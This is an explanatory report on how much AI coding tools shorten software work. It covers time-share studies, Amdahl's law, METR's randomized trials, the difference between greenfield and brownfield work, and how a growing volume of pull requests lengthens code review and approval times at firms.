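# Why AI Speeds Up First Drafts of Code More Than Maintenance and Debugging

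## Stages of software work and the limit on what faster coding can save

AI coding tools use large language models, which are systems trained to predict text, to write and change code at a developer's request. Since 2022 they have made it much faster to produce a first draft, meaning the first version of a program or feature that appears to work. Colleagues still have to read the draft, someone has to find and fix its faults, and developers keep changing the program for as long as people use it, often after the original author has left. Researchers disagree about how much AI shortens this later work, and about whether AI-written drafts make it longer. The effect on total cost could be large because, by most estimates, the later work accounts for at least half of the money spent on software.

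### From request to retirement

A clinic might want its booking program to text each patient a reminder the day before an appointment. The developers first agree on a specification, which states what the message should contain, when it should go out and what should happen if a patient has no mobile number. One of them then writes the first draft, perhaps a hundred lines of code that look up tomorrow's appointments and send the messages. Testing means running the code on chosen cases and comparing the results with the specification. One test might book a patient with no mobile number and check that the program carries on. When a test fails, the developers begin debugging, which means finding the cause of the failure and removing it.

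Most teams keep their code in a version-control system, a shared record of every change. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the units in which work passes through it. A developer records related changes, with a short description, as a commit that the team can later reverse. Once the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the shared code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change, asks for alterations and approves it. A developer then merges the pull request, making the change part of the main copy. A release packages that copy under a version number, with a list of what has changed, and makes it available to users.

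The clinic gains nothing from the reminder until the release. Winters, Rivers and Virji make the general point in *Develop, Deploy, Operate* that software has commercial value only while people use it. They also estimate that the cost of finding and fixing a fault grows with the time since it entered the code and with the number of engineers exposed to it. A mistake in a released version is more expensive to fix than one the programmer notices while writing the code, and it may also damage the company's reputation.

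Maintenance is every change after the first release, although in ordinary speech the word suggests only repair. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), distinguishes five kinds, and the reminder could need all of them. Corrective maintenance repairs a discovered problem, such as messages going out an hour late after the clocks change. Preventive maintenance repairs a fault before it does harm, as when a developer fixes code in January that would fail on 29 February. Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable while its surroundings change, as when the company that carries the messages alters its interface. Additive maintenance adds new functions, such as letting patients cancel by replying. Perfective maintenance improves existing software, for example its speed, its documentation or its maintainability, which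 is how easily developers can understand and change the code.

Each such change needs its own specification, draft, tests, review and release. It also needs regression testing, in which developers retest parts of the program that the change should not have affected. According to *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the accepted knowledge of software engineering, repeating full tests on a large program takes significant time and effort. When the clinic eventually moves its reminders to a phone app, the developers retire the old feature by notifying users, removing it and archiving its records.

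### How developers' time divides

How much time a faster first draft can save depends on how much of the work was drafting. The most detailed measurements come from before AI tools. For *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (2015), Minelli, Mocci and Lanza logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 18 developers over about 200 hours inside one code editor. Understanding the program took roughly 70% of the time, rearranging windows 14%, and editing about 5%. More than half of the recorded sessions came from a single developer, and only seven of the 18 were professionals.

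Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, repeated the exercise with 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies, over 3,148 working hours. They also recorded activity in web browsers and document editors, where developers look things up. Comprehension took 58% of the time, navigation 24%, editing 5% and other activity 13%. The share spent on comprehension was higher on projects in maintenance than on those still in development, and higher for junior developers than for senior ones.

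The 5% that both teams found is a poor estimate of the time drafting takes and is better read as a minimum. Both teams counted pauses of more than a second between bursts of activity as understanding. Some of those pauses are surely a developer deciding what to type next, which is part of writing a draft, and a tool that produces the draft takes over that deciding as well as the typing. Xia and colleagues checked their labels against video with two of the developers and found differences of under a quarter of a percentage point. But they had no separate label for thinking about code not yet written, so the check could not identify it.

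Surveys give higher figures but rely on memory. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 how they had spent the previous week. Autocomplete was available by then, but today's coding agents were not. The 484 who answered, about 8% of those invited, reported spending about 12% of their time on meetings and communication, 11% on coding new features, 9% on debugging, 6% on design and 5% on reviewing pull requests. Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive, which may have affected these figures.

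*Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several industry surveys whose estimates of coding's share of software work depend heavily on how they define coding. The market researcher IDC in 2024 and the software company Atlassian in 2025 both put it at 16%. JetBrains, which makes programming software, put it at more than 60% in 2025 because it counted debugging and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) as coding.

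The maintenance figures that textbooks repeat come from a survey of 487 organisations with their own data processing, which Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson began in late 1977. Later writers have quoted the results in conflicting versions, so Jim Bird checked them against the 1980 book in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. Staff spent on average half their time on maintenance. Of that effort, 21.7% was corrective, 23.6% adaptive and 51.3% perfective. The perfective category then included new features for customers, which took 41.8% of all maintenance effort. IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* now puts maintenance at over half of total lifetime cost, and *SWEBOK v4* attributes more than 80% of maintenance to enhancing and adapting software.

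That last proportion is in doubt. In *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (2003), Schach, Jin and colleagues classified the actual changes between successive versions of three products: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, which translates source code into a form computers can run. Repairs made up 53% to 57% of the changes, depending on how finely they counted. Lientz and Swanson's 1978 pilot study put repairs at 17.4% of effort, but fewer than half of the managers in it said they had reasonably accurate data for their answer.

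The managers had estimated time, though, while Schach and colleagues counted changes, and a count gives a one-line repair the same weight as a rewritten module. Schach and colleagues reply that a repair takes about 1.8 times the effort of an improvement of comparable size, so converting their counts into effort would widen the gap. That is true only if repairs and improvements are about equally large, which can't be determined from their counts. Both studies predate AI tools by many years. Either way, maintenance is a large part of the total, and a good deal of it, perhaps most, consists of new and adapted code, which also needs drafting.

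Some maintenance problems lie outside the code. In *Problems in application software maintenance*, Lientz and Swanson analysed the problems that the 487 organisations reported and found that users' knowledge of the system accounted for about 60% of the common variation. Faster drafting does little for users who do not understand what the program is for.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations by how many stages of software work they cover. Autocomplete suggests the next lines of code while a developer types, which speeds up writing code but leaves the other stages to people. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, was the first widely used autocomplete tool based on a language model.

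In early 2025, coding agents began to work beside the developer. An agent takes a task in ordinary language, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches, corrects and approves. Agents that work alone followed soon after. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it a written task, and it works on a remote machine and returns a pull request. The developer may see none of the code before review. Tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can now work either way. Demirer and colleagues assume that in both cases people still have to check the agent's output unless that stage is fully automated.

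### The limit on the saving

A simple formula ties the time shares to the tools. It bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who in 1967 used the underlying argument to show how little extra processors help when part of a calculation must run in sequence. Suppose a piece of work takes time T, and drafting is a share p of it. Drafting then takes pT and everything else takes (1 − p)T. A tool that makes drafting s times faster cuts the drafting time to pT/s. If the other stages take as long as before, the new total is (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole:

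speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the reminder feature takes 40 hours from request to release, and drafting takes 12 of them, so p = 0.3. A tool that drafts ten times faster cuts the 12 hours to 1.2. The other 28 hours remain, so the total falls to 29.2 hours and the work goes about 1.37 times faster. If s grew without limit and drafts appeared instantly, the 28 hours would still remain, and the speed-up would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Once drafting is ten times faster, a better drafting tool can save at most another 1.2 hours.

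If coding takes up a share p of the work, speeding up coding alone can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast, so people who disagree about how to count coding will also disagree about how much AI could save.

| Source and date | What counts as writing code | Share of time | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minelli and colleagues, 2015, before AI tools | Editing, inside one code editor | 5% | 1.05 |
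| Xia and colleagues, 2018, before AI tools | Editing, across applications | 5% | 1.05 |
| Kumar and colleagues, survey of 2024 | Coding new features | 11% | 1.12 |
| IDC, 2024, and Atlassian, 2025, in *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, narrowly defined | 16% | 1.19 |
| JetBrains, 2025, in *Knowledge Activation* | Coding, debugging and refactoring | Over 60% | Over 2.5 |

The JetBrains ceiling applies only to a tool that speeds up debugging and refactoring as well as drafting. Some of the developers in the figures from 2024 onwards already had AI tools, so where drafting time had already shrunk, the ceiling is a limit on further savings.

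The possible speedup is smaller over the software's whole lifetime. If half of all effort comes after the first release, and drafting is 30% of the effort before it, then the original draft is 15% of the total, and producing it instantly would make the whole only about 1.18 times faster. Maintenance also includes drafting code, so a tool that speeds up that drafting too can exceed this limit.

Demirer and colleagues find a stricter limit using a different model. They divide software production into layers, from lines of code up through commits and pull requests to releases. Each layer combines human effort with the output of the layer below. If the lower layer's output grows without limit while human effort at the next layer stays fixed, the next layer's output can rise by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). Here θ is the percentage by which a layer's output rises when its input from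 below rises by one percent, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The limit exists only when σ is below 1, and they estimate σ at 0.25. With θ at 0.3, as in the example, the maximum is a factor of about 1.13.

This is lower than Amdahl's 1.43 because the developer in their calculation does not move the hours saved on drafting into review or testing, while Amdahl's formula counts every saved hour. Real teams probably fall between the two assumptions. In the GitHub data of Demirer and colleagues, the gains shrink from 180% more commits to 30% more releases.

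Amdahl's formula also assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but AI changes how long they take. If agents cut the 28 remaining hours by a third, the feature takes just under 20 hours and is finished twice as fast. If developers need longer to read and debug code they did not write, and the 28 hours become 35, the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.10. At nearly 39 hours, the speed-up disappears.

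Developers report that AI tools reduce their work but that supervising the tools can be demanding. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice about six tasks. In the second round, 82% reported spending less time writing code, and the average answer showed a reduction in time for every task except reviewing. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, 83% agreed that agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Half of all respondents reported a lighter workload and also found at least five kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

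Screen recordings show how the work changes more directly than these perceptions do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research organisation METR labelled recordings of 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller proportion of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent time instead on prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and they were idle somewhat more often. The value of s in the formula should account for this added time, because counting only the time saved at the keyboard overstates how much faster the draft arrived.

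## Time saved on new code and on existing code

How much time AI saves on a draft depends on whether the draft has to fit into existing code. Developers call projects that start from scratch greenfield and those that build on existing code brownfield. The best-known savings come from small greenfield tasks. For brownfield work, which makes up most professional programming, estimates range from a 19% loss of time to gains so large that the researchers who calculated them treat them as an upper limit.

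### Why a first draft suits AI

Suppose a newly opened clinic has no booking software and wants a program that texts patients the day before an appointment. A developer can describe the job to a coding agent in a paragraph, because the program needs only a list of appointments and an account with a text-messaging service. Many designs would work, and nobody at the clinic will mind how the developer names the files. Programmers have published many small programs like this, so the model's training data very probably included something similar. The developer can also test the draft within minutes by booking herself an appointment and waiting for the text.

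That quick check may be the most important advantage. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on 123 sources, argues that AI's success at a programming task depends less on how hard the task is than on how easily someone can check the result. An agent does well when it can run a test suite or reproduce a crash, and try again if the first attempt fails.

A hospital with a twelve-year-old booking system might make the same request. Every outgoing message there has to pass through one module, which checks that the patient is still alive. The system records a missing mobile number as a row of zeros, and the billing program reads the same table of appointments at the end of each month. The developers who know these things never wrote them down. An agent could produce a reminder feature that sends texts perfectly in a trial run but bypasses the check and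 disrupts billing, and the hospital might not find out for weeks. Even a draft that avoids these mistakes has to use the existing logging, follow the team's naming habits and satisfy the colleague who reviews it. Perhaps one or two of the many designs that would have suited the clinic would be acceptable to the hospital. Michels and colleagues treat an old codebase as an extreme case of work that is hard to check, since its accumulated context amounts to a specification that nobody can test against.

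Codebase size may add to the difficulty. In *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity*, a talk on research at Stanford University, Denisov-Blanch (2025) suggested that the gains from AI fall steeply as a codebase grows from a thousand lines to ten million. He reasoned that language models use long inputs less well than short ones, that a large codebase holds more irrelevant material that can mislead them, and that its parts depend on one another in more ways. He drew the curve of this decline as an illustration, not from measurements, and the models he cited as having trouble with long inputs are no longer current.

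### Early experiments on small tasks

Most of the early experiments used tasks like the clinic's. In 2022 researchers at GitHub, which sells Copilot, asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that the developers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Michels and colleagues point out that this widely repeated figure comes from a single exercise of about two hours, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. METR's researchers add, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, that the developers could see the tests their server had to pass, and that much of the model's training data probably resembled the task. They group the experiment with Google's trial, in which Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that engineers completed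 a set task 21% faster with AI.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, reports three experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs rather than set tasks. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave autocomplete to a random selection of their developers, who completed 26% more tasks than those without it. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Much of this work was presumably on existing code, which makes the result better evidence for everyday programming than the web server experiment. But the researchers counted pull requests, so developers could raise their totals by splitting the same work into smaller ones.

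According to *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), the gains seen in experiments shrink substantially in more realistic settings. Whether researchers assigned AI at random made no significant difference. Existing code is only one possible reason for the smaller gains. Laboratory tasks are also shorter and better defined, and they don't require the coordination and quality checks of a real workplace.

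### Experienced developers in their own code

METR's 2025 trial tested conditions close to the hospital's. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did real work on projects they already helped maintain. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. The developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years and had made about 1,500 commits each.

Each developer listed jobs the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in pieces meant to take no more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each job. Because the jobs were fixed in advance, developers could not look more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as they could have if the study had counted pull requests. When AI was allowed, developers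 could use any tool they liked or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported the time they spent on each job, including any changes reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI available. Tasks with AI available took an estimated 19% longer than they would have without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had given the AI group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for that.

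Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists a cut of 38%. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and at 0.59 when they could not. But they misjudged AI's effect on how long the tasks took.

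METR could not establish why developers felt faster with AI when they were actually slower. Some reported that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. Developers also misjudge their own productivity when the question isn't about AI. In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers*, Denisov-Blanch (2025) compared 43 engineers' ratings of their productivity, relative to the global average, with a figure he calculated from their code. The ratings were off by about 30 percentile points.

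The screen recordings show where some of the lost time went. With AI available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it, in addition to time spent writing prompts. Much of this effort was wasted, because they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and wrote the code by hand. Of the developers, 75% said they read every line of the AI-written code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

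METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism, as developers were free to stop using AI when it slowed them down but believed it was helping. Another was familiarity with the work, as AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they had done before. By contrast, one developer who was using a feature of the version-control system for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. The other three causes were the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and knowledge that existed only in the developers' heads. For example, one developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual case of compatibility with older versions, which was information the model did not have.

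These causes fit the contrast between the hospital and the clinic, but the evidence for them is only suggestive. METR's trial had too few tasks to test each cause separately and included no new projects for comparison. It also can't separate the effect of the code's age from the effect of the developer's knowledge of it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), graduate students added features to an old codebase they did not know, and they worked faster with Copilot without understanding the code any better. Every student did the task without Copilot first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, AI may help more with old code when the developer does not know it, because an expert loses more by stopping to instruct a tool.

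METR's researchers warned against generalizing from the result. They thought AI might well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the slowdown even in mature projects. The slowdown was similar for the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before, and it did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use, which weakens inexperience with the tools as a possible explanation. The only developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one developer is too few to support a conclusion.

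### The trial repeated with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

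Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time. The original 16 developers took 19% longer with AI, but within about a year the estimate for the ten who returned had moved 37 percentage points in AI's favour.

METR regards the new data as unreliable and thinks the estimates are probably too low. The study needed developers who were willing to do half their tasks without AI, and a growing share no longer were. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. As a result, the sample often lacked the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time and the developers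 who relied on it most.

Other problems could distort the figures in either direction. Some developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a single task had taken. Some finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others said the quality of their work, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, differed with and without AI. Based on interviews with the participants, METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

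The new recruits gained less than the returning developers, even though the recruits' projects were more varied and included smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones, while the returning developers' projects were large and old. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI helps more with new code. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, the returning developers already had experience of working under METR's conditions, and the missing tasks may have affected one group more than the other.

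### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Because trials have become harder to run, researchers have begun to estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. She used a language model to estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the work. Deng divided those hours by the time the person had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one member of staff to about 13 for another.

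Deng considers these ratios a rough upper limit on the real gain. Deng compared the model's time estimates with human estimates for 34 sessions. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, and in most cases the model's estimate was longer. Staff also spend part of the day on work that AI does not speed up, so the gain over the whole day is smaller, as in Amdahl's law.

Task substitution, in which people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done, can inflate estimates of time saved. Suppose a developer at a hospital has 40 hours of necessary work each week. With AI she finishes it in 30 and spends the other ten building a dashboard of missed appointments, which would have taken 100 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, which implies a speed-up of 3.5 times. But without AI nobody would have spent 100 hours on the dashboard.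 On the work she would have done anyway, she is 1.33 times as fast. The hospital's gain depends on how useful the dashboard is. If it is worth as much as 15 hours of her ordinary work, she has produced 55 hours' worth in 40, or just under 1.4 times as much as before.

Deng found the same thing at METR. One colleague went through eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them would not have been done without AI. Those made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. Substituted work such as the dashboard has some value, but substitution means that a large speed-up on the tasks people give to AI can come with a modest increase in what they achieve.

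The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This suggests that trials may miss some of the gain from running several agents together, since METR's first trial measured only one task at a time. The extra tasks that parallel agents finish may, however, be less valuable.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, and asked separately how AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. This is the pattern expected from task substitution, although it rests on self-reports. Respondents recalled a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, around the time when developers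 in METR's first trial believed AI made them faster but were measurably slower with it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, applied a version of Deng's method to the public repository of OpenAI's Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. The group then added up the hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier the share was 2%, though that was only two days out of 101. It fell to about 1% for the rest of 2025.

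Even in the latest quarter of the same data, three days in four contained work that would have taken less than 12 hours by hand. Epoch AI presents these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. The three models' estimates often differed, and for the typical pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also used commit dates to infer which days people had worked, and could not check whether this was right. The repository opened in April 2025, so its oldest code was little more than a year old when the study ended, and its contributors worked on the agent they were presumably using. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much time AI saves in a ten-year-old system.

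### Whether better models finish more work

If AI's limits in existing code came mainly from weak models, stronger ones should help developers finish more. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tested this on ordinary projects. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models must change real codebases to make a set of tests pass. Hua compared the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

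Losing the better model made almost no difference. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua also found that developers who chose to switch to a newer model merged 2.4% more pull requests in the following week than those who did not, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. Hua attributes the small differences to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already handle.

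This is useful evidence about what developers delegate, but it does not measure time. A developer who completed the same pull requests in half the hours would look no different in these data. More than 90% of pull requests were already merging within a week before Fable 5 appeared, which left little room for improvement. Authors merged 95% of the sampled pull requests themselves, and about two-thirds of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were in repositories they owned, so a merge in these projects shows that the author was satisfied. On a team like the hospital's, where someone else must approve each change, a better model might make more of a difference.

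### A counterexample from a bank

One case suggests that AI can save a lot of time in an existing enterprise system when the developer knows it well. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, a large Latin American bank. The bank had planned for a team of four to spend six three-week periods building a platform on which people without an account could sign documents digitally. One engineer working with AI agents delivered all five features in three periods, in August and September 2025, using an eighth of the planned labour. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI-written code without structural changes. All 113 integration tests, which check that the parts work together, passed, and later checks found one defect before release.

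The engineer had more than eight years of professional experience, four of them with the bank's own systems. Before any agent wrote code, the engineer and a specification agent produced a detailed document for each feature, stating what the agent should build, which files it could change, which tests had to pass and what it must not touch. This recorded much of the unwritten knowledge of an old system in a form that the agent could use and the engineer could check. Older systems whose behaviour nobody had documented were still the most frequent cause of rework.

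The case is weaker evidence than it appears from its numbers. The comparison is with a plan, not with a second team that built the same platform without AI, and the engineer was also one of the researchers. The engineer set up the project's repositories in the first three weeks, so much of the code was new, with old systems around it. The time to finish a piece of work stayed at 15 to 20 days throughout the project, which the researchers attribute to scheduled testing, accessibility approvals and handovers to other teams.

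### How much of the gap researchers have measured

Peng and colleagues' 55.8% speedup and METR's 19% slowdown come from experiments that differed in tools, developers, task length and year, so the gap between them does not measure the difference between new and existing code. Michels and colleagues suspect that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code, which would explain much of the disagreement among studies. However, they found no study in their collection that separated AI's effect by the age of the codebase.

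The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from the Stanford research that Denisov-Blanch presented in 2025. His group trained a model to score each commit as a panel of 10 to 15 expert engineers would, judging how much working functionality it added. Using data up to the first quarter of 2025, from 136 teams in 27 companies, he estimated how much AI had raised output on different kinds of work:

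| | New project | Existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 30–40% | 15–20% |
| Complex tasks | 10–15% | 0–10% |

On simple tasks, the gain from AI in existing code is about half the gain in new projects. The complexity of the task matters at least as much as the age of the code, because AI sped up simple changes to existing code more than complex work on new projects. AI might therefore speed up work on the hospital's reminder more than work on a difficult new program, as long as the change is simple, which can be hard to tell in advance in an old system.

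Denisov-Blanch offers these numbers only as a rough guide. A set of Denisov-Blanch's slides from later in 2025 puts the gain on simple new tasks at 30–35% in one place and 35–40% in another. The teams chose whether and how to use AI, so those working on new projects may have differed in other ways. Some teams became up to 20% less productive. The estimates also depend on a scoring model that the group built, though its scores had a correlation above 0.85 with the human experts' scores.

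Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with the agents of 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap is closing. METR's two trials are reasonable evidence that AI has become more useful in mature code, since the ten developers who returned for the second trial probably saved time, while the group they belonged to in the first trial lost time. But agents have very likely become faster at new code as well, and if those savings grew by more, the gap has widened. Michels and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question, in which developers do identical tasks in new codebases and in ones five to ten years old, with AI use randomly assigned. It would require developers who agree to do half of the work by hand, and METR had trouble finding them even for pay.

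## How extra code slows review

A coding agent might finish the hospital's reminder feature in an afternoon, but the team can't release it until a colleague has read and approved it. With AI, reviewers receive more and larger changes, while the number of people who know the code stays about the same. Two economists who studied 655 firms found that changes took 56% longer to be approved after a firm adopted coding agents. Bug reports did not rise, so some of the delay may come from reviewers catching mistakes before release.

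### How the queue forms

Suppose two of the hospital's developers know the messaging module well enough to judge changes to it. Together they can review ten changes a week, and eight arrive. The simplest queue model treats the two as one reviewer and assumes that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to read. The average time from submission to approval is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of changes they can review in a week and λ is the number that arrive. With eight arriving, approval takes half a week on average. With nine, it takes a whole week, so 12.5% more changes double the delay. If ten or more arrive, the backlog grows until the reviewers read less carefully, someone else learns the module, or colleagues submit fewer changes.

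Larger changes have the same effect. If each one takes about 11% longer to read, the reviewers can handle nine a week instead of ten. With the original eight changes still arriving each week, each one now takes a full week to get through review.

Companies report that pull requests are growing in both number and size. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in that answer.

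*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from Faros AI, an engineering analytics vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request was 154% larger, so they had about five times as much code to review. Yet they completed only 21% more tasks, and review took 91% longer. These teams may also differ from others in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these differences.

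Even a company that builds coding agents has this problem. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* quotes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic. Fung said that writing code and tests rarely slows her team any more, but verification, code review and security now do.

A change also takes longer to review if the person submitting it has not read it. Someone who wrote the code by hand can usually explain the reasons for it, but someone who submits an agent's pull request may never have read the code. The reviewer is then the first person to read it, and has to work out what the change is for as well as whether it works. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about review, includes several complaints about this. One practitioner felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code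 than after spending twice as long writing code.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what burdens reviewers. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft, and the fourth was an intern there. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they review a lot of code, and then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, a 9% response rate.

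Large pull requests were the most common complaint. Of those who answered, 47% said they encountered pull requests that were too large at least half the time, and 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted writing, while 13% said it happened less often. Nearly half (49%) said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain their own changes, while 26% disagreed. Similarly, 40% said subtly wrong code had become more common, and 26% disagreed. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported bug but would have disrupted how nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed the problem only after merging the change.

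More respondents said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become rarer (47%) than said they had become more common (20%). Respondents split evenly on whether changes arrived with too little evidence of testing. AI makes descriptions and tests easier to write, so more pull requests may now have them. But interviewees complained that the descriptions often left out why the author wanted the change.

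### Approval times at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measure the review delay instead of surveying reviewers about it. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' code, their tasks in the planning program Jira and their calendar meetings. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This isolates the effect of AI if the firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways, but it would mislead if firms tended to buy AI agents just as they were pushing for more output anyway.

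The estimates have changed between versions of the paper as the data grew. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the 14 November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved Jira issues, tasks whose code has gone into use, rose by 13.7%, but Chen and Stratton call that result borderline. The earlier generation of AI assistants had almost no effect on resolved issues.

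Much of the extra code sat waiting for review. The time between submitting a pull request and getting approval rose by 56.1%. Each change waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. These figures measure elapsed time, so a reviewer who comments on Monday and returns on Wednesday adds two days to the total, even if the reading takes only half an hour. Reviewers were also doing more work, since comments per change rose by 38.6%.

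Chen and Stratton use a model of software production to estimate that, in response, firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 22.7% and increased the labour they spent on review by 43.4%. A team that used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and ten reviewing it would now spend about 15.5 hours writing and 14.3 reviewing, so nearly all the time saved on writing would go into reviewing.

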